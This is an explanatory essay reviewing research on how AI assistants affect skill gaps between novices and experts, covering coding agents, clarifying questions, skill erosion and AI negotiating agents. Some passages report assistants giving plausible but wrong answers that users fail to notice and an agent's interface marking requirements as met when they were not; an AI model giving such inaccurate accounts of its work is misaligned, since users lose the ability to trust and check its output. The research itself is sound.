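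Experience with AI seems to stay useful when models are upgraded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output. The gain associated with accumulated use of AI stayed the same after the researchers accounted for three releases of Anthropic's models. Their method can't detect an improvement that reached users and non-users alike, and it doesn't show what the experienced developers had learned.

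Replay also holds the task fixed, while people who get a better model may attempt harder work. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft of a routine email 90% of the time, but the newer model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to ask for difficult emails next. On those, the newer model succeeds 70% of the time and the older one 30%. Most of the newer model's users have moved on to difficult emails, so its success rate on the second request is 72%, against 83% for the older model. A live trial that counted successes would therefore favour the older model, even though a test on the same emails would favour the newer one.

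In the conversations Potts and Sudhof studied, fluent users attempted much more complex tasks. If skilled users take on harder work after an upgrade and novices don't, the gap in their success rates could narrow while the gap in the value of their work widens. Li points out that an early trial could also miss a model's improvement, because people who have learned not to ask the old model for something may not discover that the new one can do it.

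### Why narrowing can reverse

In Jahani and colleagues' formula, a better model always narrows the absolute gap because quality has a ceiling. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show that the gap can narrow and then widen when a job has more than one task and quality has no ceiling. In their model, each worker has a skill level for each of two tasks and hands a task to the AI whenever the AI does it better. In the simplest case, output is the square root of the product of the two skill levels, so improving at one task adds more output for a worker who is better at the other.

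Suppose the tasks are writing a reconciliation script and checking it. The bookkeeper's levels are 4 and 9, which give an output of √(4 × 9) = 6. The newcomer's are 1 and 4, which give √(1 × 4) = 2. The AI writes scripts but can't check them.

| AI's level at writing scripts | Bookkeeper's output | Newcomer's output | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
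| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |

An AI that writes scripts as well as the bookkeeper helps only the newcomer, so the gap halves. Once it writes better than both of them, they differ only in checking, and each improvement in the scripts adds more to the output of the person who checks better. The absolute gap ends up larger than it was without AI, although the ratio stays at half its original value. If the AI could also check scripts better than the bookkeeper, the gap would disappear, since writing and checking are the only skills considered here.

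The outcome changes if people are good at different things. A programmer might write scripts at level 9 and check them at level 1, for an output of 3, while a clerk writes at level 1 and checks at level 4, for an output of 2. An AI that writes at level 9 lifts the clerk to 6 and leaves the programmer at 3. An AI that checks at level 4 lifts the programmer to 6 and leaves the clerk at 2, widening the gap from 1 to 4. Whether AI narrows the gap depends on whose weakness it makes up for.

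Benzell and Myers list ten experiments with generative AI, of which seven found that it narrowed gaps and three found that it widened them. They suggest that narrowing has been common because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and because AI has been better than the weakest workers but not the best. Among 1,618 Americans, verbal and math scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation Benzell and Myers examined. They expect the narrowing to slow and possibly reverse as AI overtakes the best workers at a task. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model, from *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026), inequality can also move in either direction as AI tools improve.

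Skills may be related differently within a single firm than across an occupation. If a firm hires people of similar overall ability, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at the other, because people who are better at both would have a better job elsewhere. The same tool could then narrow gaps across the occupation but widen them among colleagues, so an experiment in one company is a poor guide to the occupation.

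The model assumes that workers always know when the AI is better than they are, but the Kenyan business owners and the consultants with the misleading spreadsheet did not. It also assumes that everyone is equally good at using AI. Benzell and Myers say their predictions would become less clear if using AI were itself a task and people who were good at it were weak at others, as with a newcomer to bookkeeping who is fluent with AI.

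## Which user skills still separate good results from poor ones?

A newcomer to bookkeeping who is fluent with AI can overtake a bookkeeper who has never used it only if skill with the tool now counts for more than knowledge of the trade. Two of the studies closest to this question seem to contradict each other because they judged skill by much the same behaviour but gave it different names. Anand and Idan found that skill with AI predicted who gained from ChatGPT and that knowledge of the subject did not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined hundreds of thousands of coding sessions and concluded that knowledge of the subject mattered most.

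### Learning with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan's students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work, and then sat an exam. The exam measured what they learned, not the quality of work they produced with AI. Students who used ChatGPT averaged 56%, and those who used textbooks, videos and other ordinary resources averaged 48%. The gain from ChatGPT did not depend detectably on students' grades (p = 0.59) or pre-test scores (p = 0.2), but it did depend on their "AI interaction competence" (p < 0.05). Novices gained more than students who already knew the subject, but only if their competence was high.

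Anand and Idan list competence among the things that students rated in a survey before the study, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and that students never rated themselves on it. If it came from the survey, it may partly reflect confidence. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, so the students who sat the exam in each group may have differed in ways other than access to ChatGPT.

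Prior knowledge may also have mattered more than the main result suggests. In an exploratory analysis, the students without ChatGPT who knew least at the start improved most, probably because they had most to learn. Gains were more even with ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT users who knew least had no obvious advantage over similar students using ordinary resources. Anand and Idan suggest that these ChatGPT users may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a misleading answer.

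Some novices in the ChatGPT group also received a "conceptual map", a list of essential topics with a suggested study order. They averaged 45%, against 38% for novices with ChatGPT alone, and their scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. The map seemed to help students with low AI competence most. Both this pattern and the higher average could be due to chance (p between 0.05 and 0.10), and the groups were small because Anand and Idan split the novices four ways. Another group of novices studied for four hours a day instead of three and averaged 37%, so the extra time made no difference.

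The map covered what to ask about but not how to ask it. If the weaker students didn't know what to ask about, part of their apparent lack of skill with AI was ignorance of the subject. An assistant could offer a beginner such a map unprompted, so better intent inference might make up for this weakness.

### Do people improve with practice?

If people learn to use AI well by using it, newcomers should catch up in time. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared a week of conversations from February 2026 by how long ago the user had signed up, with Claude judging whether each conversation succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than the rest. The difference was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model,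 the type of use and the user's country. Longer-standing users were more likely to refine work over several rounds and less likely to hand over a whole task at once.

These users may have learned to get more out of Claude, but they may also have been better at it from the start. Early adopters were often technical people with demanding work, and people who got poor results are more likely to have left. Departures alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%, and nobody improves. If half of the less successful users stop using Claude within six months, the remaining users average about 73%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. Its controls can't remove it because people who stopped using Claude don't appear in the data.

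*Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and compared the same people's earlier and later conversations. Users' task completion rate rose by only 0–2% as they gained experience. The heaviest users were more successful than light users from their first conversations, and the differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals over time.

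That favours selection over learning, but task completion was hard to measure. A language model judged it, and two people who judged a sample of the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them. The model also tended to mark a conversation as incomplete when the user had no definite task, such as when they typed only "Hi". Together, the two studies suggest that casual practice adds a few percentage points at most. Professional use may teach people more, since the developers whose firm ordered them to double their output gained more as they accumulated experience with AI.

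### Harder prompts, harder answers

A user's skill might also affect how sophisticated the assistant's answers are. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompts and answers in a million conversations from November 2025. The average levels of prompts and answers were closely correlated across 117 countries (0.925) and across US states (0.928). They take this to suggest that the way people prompt determines how effective the AI can be. They say Claude can give sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated.

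The subject of the conversation could explain much of the correlation. Prompts about software took an average of 13.8 years of schooling to understand, and so did the answers. Prompts about managing one's personal life took 9.1 years and the answers 9.4. A country where most people ask about software will have a high average for both, even if the wording of prompts has no effect on the answers.

An answer that is harder to read isn't necessarily better, and a plain explanation may be exactly what a novice needs. Appel and colleagues found that, across countries, conversations with more sophisticated prompts succeeded less often, perhaps because more educated users attempt harder tasks. They found the opposite across US states, but that relationship disappeared after they accounted for other differences.

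In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic reports a correlation of 0.87 across individual conversations, with answers averaging about one year of schooling above the prompts. The difference was largest when users described something for Claude to build, at 2.6 years for images, 1.9 for games and 1.7 for apps and websites. It was about zero for blog posts and academic papers. Claude seems to go furthest beyond the user's wording when a short description leaves it the most choices, although part of the difference may arise because people type tersely and Claude writes polished prose.

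If every answer were written one year above the user's own level, the absolute gap between users would stay the same. A person writing at a level of 10 years would get an answer at 11, and a person writing at 14 would get one at 15, still four years apart.

### Novices and experts in Claude Code

Coding sessions provide better evidence of success than ordinary conversations because they leave traces such as test results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it.

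Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session's transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating doesn't depend on the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notice the unusual case it gets wrong.

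Claude also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or a user who confirmed the result was right. A session "hit trouble" if it had clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts at the same thing. To make the sessions comparable, Anthropic adjusted the results for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

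| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Sessions in the higher group reached verified success about twice as often, a gap of 13 to 18 percentage points. Most of that gap is between novices and intermediates, since intermediates and experts differ by at most 5 points. If the rating measures knowledge of the subject, a newcomer to bookkeeping needs a working knowledge of it, rather than twenty years of experience, to get most of the benefit.

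Experts also recovered from trouble more often, reaching verified success in 15% of troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. The estimated value of their troubled work was about twice as high, which suggests that they did so despite facing harder problems.

Each expert prompt also led to more work. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 600 words of output, while an expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. After Anthropic accounted for differences in the type of work, occupation and model used, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% between novice and expert. The raw difference was 140%, so more than half of it seems to come from those other factors. More actions also don't necessarily mean better results, because an agent can take many steps in the wrong direction.

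### What the expertise rating measures

Claude looked for three signs of expertise: how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The first is specification skill and the second is close to checking skill. Correcting Claude takes both knowledge of the subject and the confidence to object.

The rating therefore depends on what a user writes, and two people with the same knowledge can get different ratings. If the bookkeeper types only "reconcile these two files" and accepts the result, she shows little of her twenty years' experience. If the newcomer pastes in a list of rules that a colleague wrote, he may look like an expert. Better intent inference could make up for imprecise wording but not for ignorance of the firm. Anthropic's data can't separate imprecise wording from ignorance,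 so its finding doesn't show how much of the experts' advantage would remain with a better assistant.

How the session goes can also affect the expertise rating. A user has more chances to make informed follow-up requests when Claude does well, and may sound confused when it struggles. Because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, a misleading transcript could distort both judgments in the same direction.

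The measure of success may favour experts too. If a novice gets a working script and closes the window without running tests or saying thank you, the session doesn't count as a verified success. Anthropic suggests that managers, who had the highest verified success of any occupation, may similarly be more likely to say when they have what they wanted. The gap in at least partial success, 77% against 91–92%, is less affected because that measure doesn't require verification.

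Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it could not see what happened after a session ended. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check. It covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their session logs. A language model gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, and people who graded a sample of 100 sessions gave about the same scores. But only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. Developers may discard code for good reasons, such as having learned from a first attempt, but they clearly don't always keep all the code from sessions rated successful.

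Saved code can also be faulty. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Saved code can count as evidence of success in Anthropic's measure even if it is insecure.

In the same logs, users still did much of the work of clarifying requests. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who kept to one goal and corrected the agent in detail. Another type, the "vague requester", left most decisions to the agent. An assistant that asked more questions would save both types from having to make some corrections, which vague requesters might otherwise never make.

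### How much a coding background still helps

Comparing occupations gives the clearest sign that a coding background is losing value. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software workers. Software workers reached at least partial success 89% of the time and everyone else 88%. Anthropic concludes that agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming.

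The gap in success rates between people in software and people outside it stayed at five percentage points for seven months while both groups improved. The relative gap must therefore have shrunk, as it would if success rates had risen from 29% and 24% to 39% and 34%. Anthropic released new models during those months, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Any gains in how well those models understood requests didn't narrow the absolute gap. However, that gap was already small, and much smaller than the one between novices and others.

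Occupation is a weak measure of coding knowledge. People in law or finance who use a coding agent may know more about code than most of their colleagues. Claude also had to infer occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions. Two studies of students measured coding knowledge directly.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a 12-question quiz on web programming, then asked them to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, both running on GPT-4.1. Among students using the chatbot, those with higher quiz scores built games that met more of the requirements. With the agent, almost everyone did well, and quiz scores made no detectable difference.

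When Balepur and colleagues asked students about the code in their own finished games, such as what a piece of it did and what would happen if it changed, those with higher coding quiz scores did better whichever tool they had used. Agent users did much worse overall than chatbot users. The agent closed the gap between students with more and less coding knowledge in the quality of the finished games, but not in how well they understood the code.

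Everyone in that experiment had a written list of what the game should do, which they could copy into a prompt. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), users had to describe the program themselves. The participants were 100 students in Zurich who had all taken an introductory computer science course. They tried out sample applications, then prompted an AI to reproduce or extend them. They could test the result but never saw the code, so they couldn't use their programming knowledge to repair it.

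Thorgeirsson and colleagues found that students with higher scores on a computer science test tended to build better applications (a correlation of 0.39), as did students who wrote better essays (0.29). When they accounted for general reasoning ability, the correlations were 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing, and the writing result could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Better prompts, as graded by an expert who knew nothing else about the students, also went with better applications (0.48). Students who said they used language models more often tended to build worse ones (−0.26), which is further evidence that practice alone doesn't make people good at this.

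The two studies probably found different results because of who specified the task. When someone else has written the requirements, a student with little coding knowledge can pass them on, as less educated people in Argentina did with the boss's questions. Training in computer science still helps when users must turn what they see into requirements themselves. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it teaches people to break a problem into parts and gives them the vocabulary to describe it. Both help users specify a task, so users of a better assistant might need less of either. Their results are correlations, though, and the study included no complete beginners.

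### Skill with AI or knowledge of the subject?

Anand and Idan measure AI interaction competence from nearly the same behaviour that Anthropic uses to measure domain expertise: precise requests, checks of the output and corrections. A student who did all of this would count as good with AI in Anand and Idan's study and as a subject expert in Anthropic's. Potts and Sudhof also grade AI fluency from users' behaviour in transcripts. In these studies, such behaviour goes with better results, but they can't show whether it comes from knowing the tool or knowing the subject.

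To isolate the effect of prior knowledge, researchers have to measure it before people start using AI. Anand and Idan did this and found that it made no detectable difference to how much students learned. That is plausible because ChatGPT could explain the subject to anyone who asked. In Zurich, where the task was on computer science, prior knowledge of the subject did predict results. At IG Group, a British trading firm, marketers who knew what a good article looked like matched the specialists when using AI, but technologists with the same tools did not. In Kenya, business skill also seems to have determined who gained from the AI adviser, although stronger and weaker business owners sent it similar messages.

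This evidence suggests that a coding background loses value when the program is only a means to something else. The bookkeeper no longer needs to write Python to get a reconciliation script, because Claude can write it and she can say what it must do. She still needs to know bookkeeping to decide which rules apply and recognise a wrong total. Similarly, a coding background remains valuable to a software engineer who uses an agent on software, because coding is the domain expertise for that work.

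Better intent inference is most likely to replace users' knowledge of rules that appear in every textbook, such as how to treat credit notes. Anthropic says that if the returns to expertise began to fall, it would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. The newcomer would benefit first, since he lacks the common rules as well as the local ones. The bookkeeper would still have the advantage of knowing the firm's own habits until someone wrote them down where the assistant could read them.

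## Who notices when the assistant guesses wrong?

Even an assistant that could read the firm's habits would sometimes misinterpret them or the request, and the user would have to notice. The newcomer could see that the literal assistant's script had failed, but he couldn't see the two mistakes behind the "0 differences" result from the assistant that guessed. As inference improves, wrong guesses become rarer but also harder to tell from right ones, because the answer reads well, fits most of what the user said and runs without an error.

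Suppose a weak assistant misreads 40 of 100 requests. Its mistakes are obvious, so a newcomer catches 80% of them and a skilled bookkeeper catches 95%, which leaves him with 8 faulty results and her with 2. A better assistant misreads only 20, but these mistakes are harder to spot. If he now catches half and she still catches 95%, he is left with 10 faulty results and she with 1. The newcomer is worse off despite the better assistant, and the gap in faulty results widens from 6 to 9. If he caught 60%, he would have 8 faulty results, as before. The change in the gap therefore depends on how much people's catch rates fall as assistants seem to understand them better.

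### After the assistant has asked

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering clarifying questions changes how carefully people read the answer that follows. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as buying earbuds or finding an apartment in Chicago. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an open preference. For example, the brief for one part required a smart lock to be in place within a week but left open whether the participant wanted to install it themselves.

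Half the participants got an answer immediately. The assistant asked the other half about their preferences in two of the three parts, and its answer followed their choices. Zheng and colleagues had prepared the text in advance so that one of each person's three answers was correct and the other two each broke one requirement. For example, a faulty answer might recommend a lock that the participant could install, as they had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

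| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Fault in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| Fault in a part it had not asked about | – | 43% |

All these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all the extra faults accepted by people who had answered questions were in the parts they had discussed with the assistant. They accepted other faults about as often as people who had answered no questions. They may have felt that a part was settled once they had talked about it, or relaxed on seeing their own choice in the text. The experiment can't separate these explanations. They also felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its answers, although their general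 trust in it was not detectably higher.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. People became more willing to accept answers in general, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. The questions were also useful, because participants asked for changes as a matter of taste in 11% of cases instead of 19%. In real use, questions should make some faults rarer, but the study held the number of faults fixed. At these acceptance rates, people would accept fewer faulty answers only if the questions reduced the number of such answers by more than a quarter.

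The experiment did not compare novices with experts. Participants could find every fault by checking the answer against a list of requirements on the same screen, which takes attention but no special knowledge. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error, which required reading the sources. The newcomer to bookkeeping has a harder task still, because no list in front of him mentions credit notes. A vague suspicion may not help him much either. When participants said afterwards that they had suspected a problem without identifying it, they had still accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time.

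### Failures that leave no trace in the conversation

Potts and Sudhof did compare users by skill, but the skill was in using AI. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a month from WildChat, from May 2023 to July 2025, and excluded two large batches of unusual ones from their main comparisons. One model graded fluency, three others looked for signs of trouble, and a final model decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, for instance because the user had objected.

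The most fluent users had at least one failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the least fluent users'. Entirely invisible failures made up 22% of the most fluent users' failures and 86% of the least fluent users'. The rest were a mixture.

The difference is smaller as a share of all conversations. Entirely invisible failures occurred in about 14% of conversations for the most fluent users and 21% for the least fluent. With mixed cases included, the figures are 26% for the most fluent and 21% for the least. Fluent users therefore also had hidden failures, but they attempted much harder tasks and caught many more of the problems. Fluency still predicted success after Potts and Sudhof controlled for conversation length, complexity and subject.

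In one kind of invisible failure, the "silent mismatch", the assistant misreads the user's intent and answers a different question, but the answer is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it. The least fluent users were more strongly associated with the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without reaching their goal and says nothing.

The link between fluency and visible failure comes partly from how they were measured. The grader counted pushing back as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence, and a failure becomes visible largely when the user pushes back. Silence is also hard to interpret, since someone who stops typing may be satisfied or may have spotted the mistake and given up. Other models did all the labelling, and the assistants they judged, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, are now old. Newer assistants make fewer mistakes, but these data can't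 show whether users notice a larger or smaller share of them.

Domain expertise also helps people notice mistakes. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, a study of AI-assisted test-taking, experts mainly used the assistant to check answers they had already worked out. They tended to recognise and ignore its invented facts, but other users often did not.

### Do people still learn to check?

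Experts acquired that knowledge by doing the work themselves. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI depend largely on people who built their judgment before AI existed, and that too few successors will build the same judgment. Several experiments now test a small part of this prediction by taking the assistant away and measuring what people can do alone.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people in total. The assistant, GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and get it without explaining anything. This is close to an extreme case of intent inference. People solved a series of fraction or reading problems with or without the assistant, then did three more alone. They could skip any problem.

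| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. The second trial instead used a test that participants took beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

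In that second trial, 61% of people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the later problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had the assistant. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, which suggests that more capable or more motivated people chose not to use it, even though all the groups had scored about the same beforehand. This may also explain some of the difference between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the final problems came immediately afterward, and people's pay did not depend on their answers.

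Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the skills people need to check AI's work. They gave 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts. According to Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

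Shen and Tamkin credit the better scores of the group without AI to the errors they ran into and had to fix. If they are right, an assistant that understands a request at once and writes working code also removes chances to learn. But not all AI users learned less. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to group them by how they worked. Groups that asked about concepts or asked for explanations of the code averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while groups that handed over the coding or debugging averaged 24% to 39%. Each average comes from only a few people, who chose their own approach.

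A student experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found that people may not remember the code they submitted. Right after the session, 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who used it.

Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 supervised minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). More of the AI group broke the rules of the first test, but most of the gain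 remained when Contractor and Reyes allowed for this. They also calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports similarly that students who had used AI to summarise legal materials did better on a later analysis without it.

The results probably differ largely because of what people did with the assistant and why. Contractor and Reyes paid students according to their performance and gave everyone the same time, so finishing early brought no advantage. Of those who used AI, 61% used it only for help, mostly to explain concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. The 9%, probably fewer than ten people, handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but when they wrote alone a week later, that advantage was gone. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told participants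 to work as fast as they could, and participants in the fraction trials had nothing to gain from understanding the answers. Much office work is closer to those conditions than to a supervised study session.

Few of these experiments show what happens to the skill gap. In Contractor and Reyes's study, AI raised scores mainly in the middle of the distribution and left the top and bottom largely unchanged. They also cite a trial in which using an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Autor registered the trial, as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, to test whether such a tool helps lawyers at different levels of expertise gain skill faster. If only the seniors learn from using it, the gap in unaided work widens. In Argentina, using the assistant did not reliably narrow the gap between more and less educated people in their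 later unaided work.

Teachers and employers may not see a loss of skill while people still have the assistant. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online mathematics platform to compare questions that AI answers easily with questions it does not. After ChatGPT's release, students' later results on the questions AI answers easily fell relative to the others in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised tests would have concluded that students were remembering more. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' usage data has the same limitation, because it records what people produce with AI and not what they can do without it. Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

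### Showing the guesses

Assistants could make their guesses easier to catch by listing them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that does this for a web-browsing agent. It lists the requirements the agent worked to, marks each as met, unmet or unknown, states the agent's assumptions, and links each item to the evidence. In one task, it showed that the agent had considered other breeds of dog but had assumed the most common one.

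Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's finished answers were right, using either this interface or the agent's ordinary log. They took about 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the log, but the interface hardly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log. The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement it had wrongly counted as met got a green tick. Several participants accepted answers because the plan or the assumptions looked reasonable.

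All twelve participants had some experience with agents, so the test can't show whether the interface helps novices most. A list of assumptions is most useful to someone who knows which ones are wrong. A newcomer who reads "assumed there are no credit notes" at least learns that credit notes exist, but he will ask the bookkeeper about them only if he realises that the line matters. Prompting people to reflect may not be enough. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of a revision were about three times as high with direct AI feedback as with prompts to reflect, because novices often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

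Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could state which requirements it has checked, run extra checks on the parts it asked about, and invite users to compare the answer with what they need, but they have not tested these ideas. The earlier research they review gives some support to related measures. People relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, and they rejected more wrong answers when they could see sources. Making people think before they accept advice also reduced overreliance, but people liked those systems less.

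AI tutors can be designed to protect learning. Fan describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that steered learners towards using AI as a tutor, and four found higher scores afterwards. Brookings doubts that such tutors will spread, because a student who wants the answer will switch to an assistant that gives it.

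A tutor that gives hints withholds the answer a student asks for, on the assumption that the student also wants to learn. Better intent inference could in principle help an assistant recognise when that is true. But a new employee who asks for a reconciliation script wants the script, while his employer may want him to be able to check one by the end of the year. The assistant can't infer the employer's aim from the request, so the employer would have to include it in the assistant's standing instructions.

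## Who gains when agents bargain on people's behalf?

When an agent bargains for someone, the person on the other side wants the opposite result, whereas an employer who writes an assistant's standing instructions and the employee who uses it both want good work from it. Suppose a dealer would pay a woman $18,000 for her used car, and a man who wants that model would have to pay a dealer $22,000. Any price in between is better for both of them than going to the dealer, so they have $4,000 to divide. If their agents are equally good, they might settle on $20,000. If she alone gets a better agent and the price rises to $20,500, she gains $500 and he loses $500. If he then gets the same agent, the price returns to $20,000, and both are paying for an upgrade that gets neither of them a better price.

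A better assistant improves the newcomer's reconciliation script regardless of which assistant the bookkeeper uses. In an argument over price, however, the outcome depends on how much better one side's agent is than the other's. If everyone's agent improves, both sides benefit only if the agents find deals that people would have missed or terms that suit both. Novices could therefore get worse prices even with better agents, if better intent inference improved their opponents' agents more.

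### Writing instructions for the agent

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, set up a market with the same figures as the example. Each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it, which negotiated with other participants' agents. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, gave examples of good and bad ones, and let people simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. The more of the $4,000 someone's agents won, the larger their bonus, and a negotiation without a deal earned nothing. For comparison, people also negotiated the same sale directly with each other.

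Although everyone had the same goal, results were, if anything, more spread out when agents bargained than when people bargained for themselves. When Imas and colleagues matched each person's agents against different opponents, results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The writers' measured characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in results, while the text of their prompts, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63%. The two shares may overlap, because people's characteristics influence what they write. The agents had no information about the people they represented, yet those people's gender and personality helped predict how well the agents did, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people.

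*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective. This is specification skill applied to agents. The paper also warns of "specification hazard", treating a prompt as a contract that can't cover every situation. A person who hires a human negotiator can offer a commission, which gives the negotiator a reason to seek a good price in situations the contract leaves out. A commission doesn't motivate an AI agent, and the user can't inspect the objective the agent acquired in training, so the result depends on how the agent fills the gaps.

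Better inference might reduce these differences. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas, describes bad prompts as setting strict limits, such as a maximum price, and good ones as describing strategy and goals in detail. It suggests that results could become more alike as developers train agents to negotiate, because the agents would respond more to what people want than to how they phrase it. Simply switching to better models made little difference in the experiment.

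### An interview instead of a prompt

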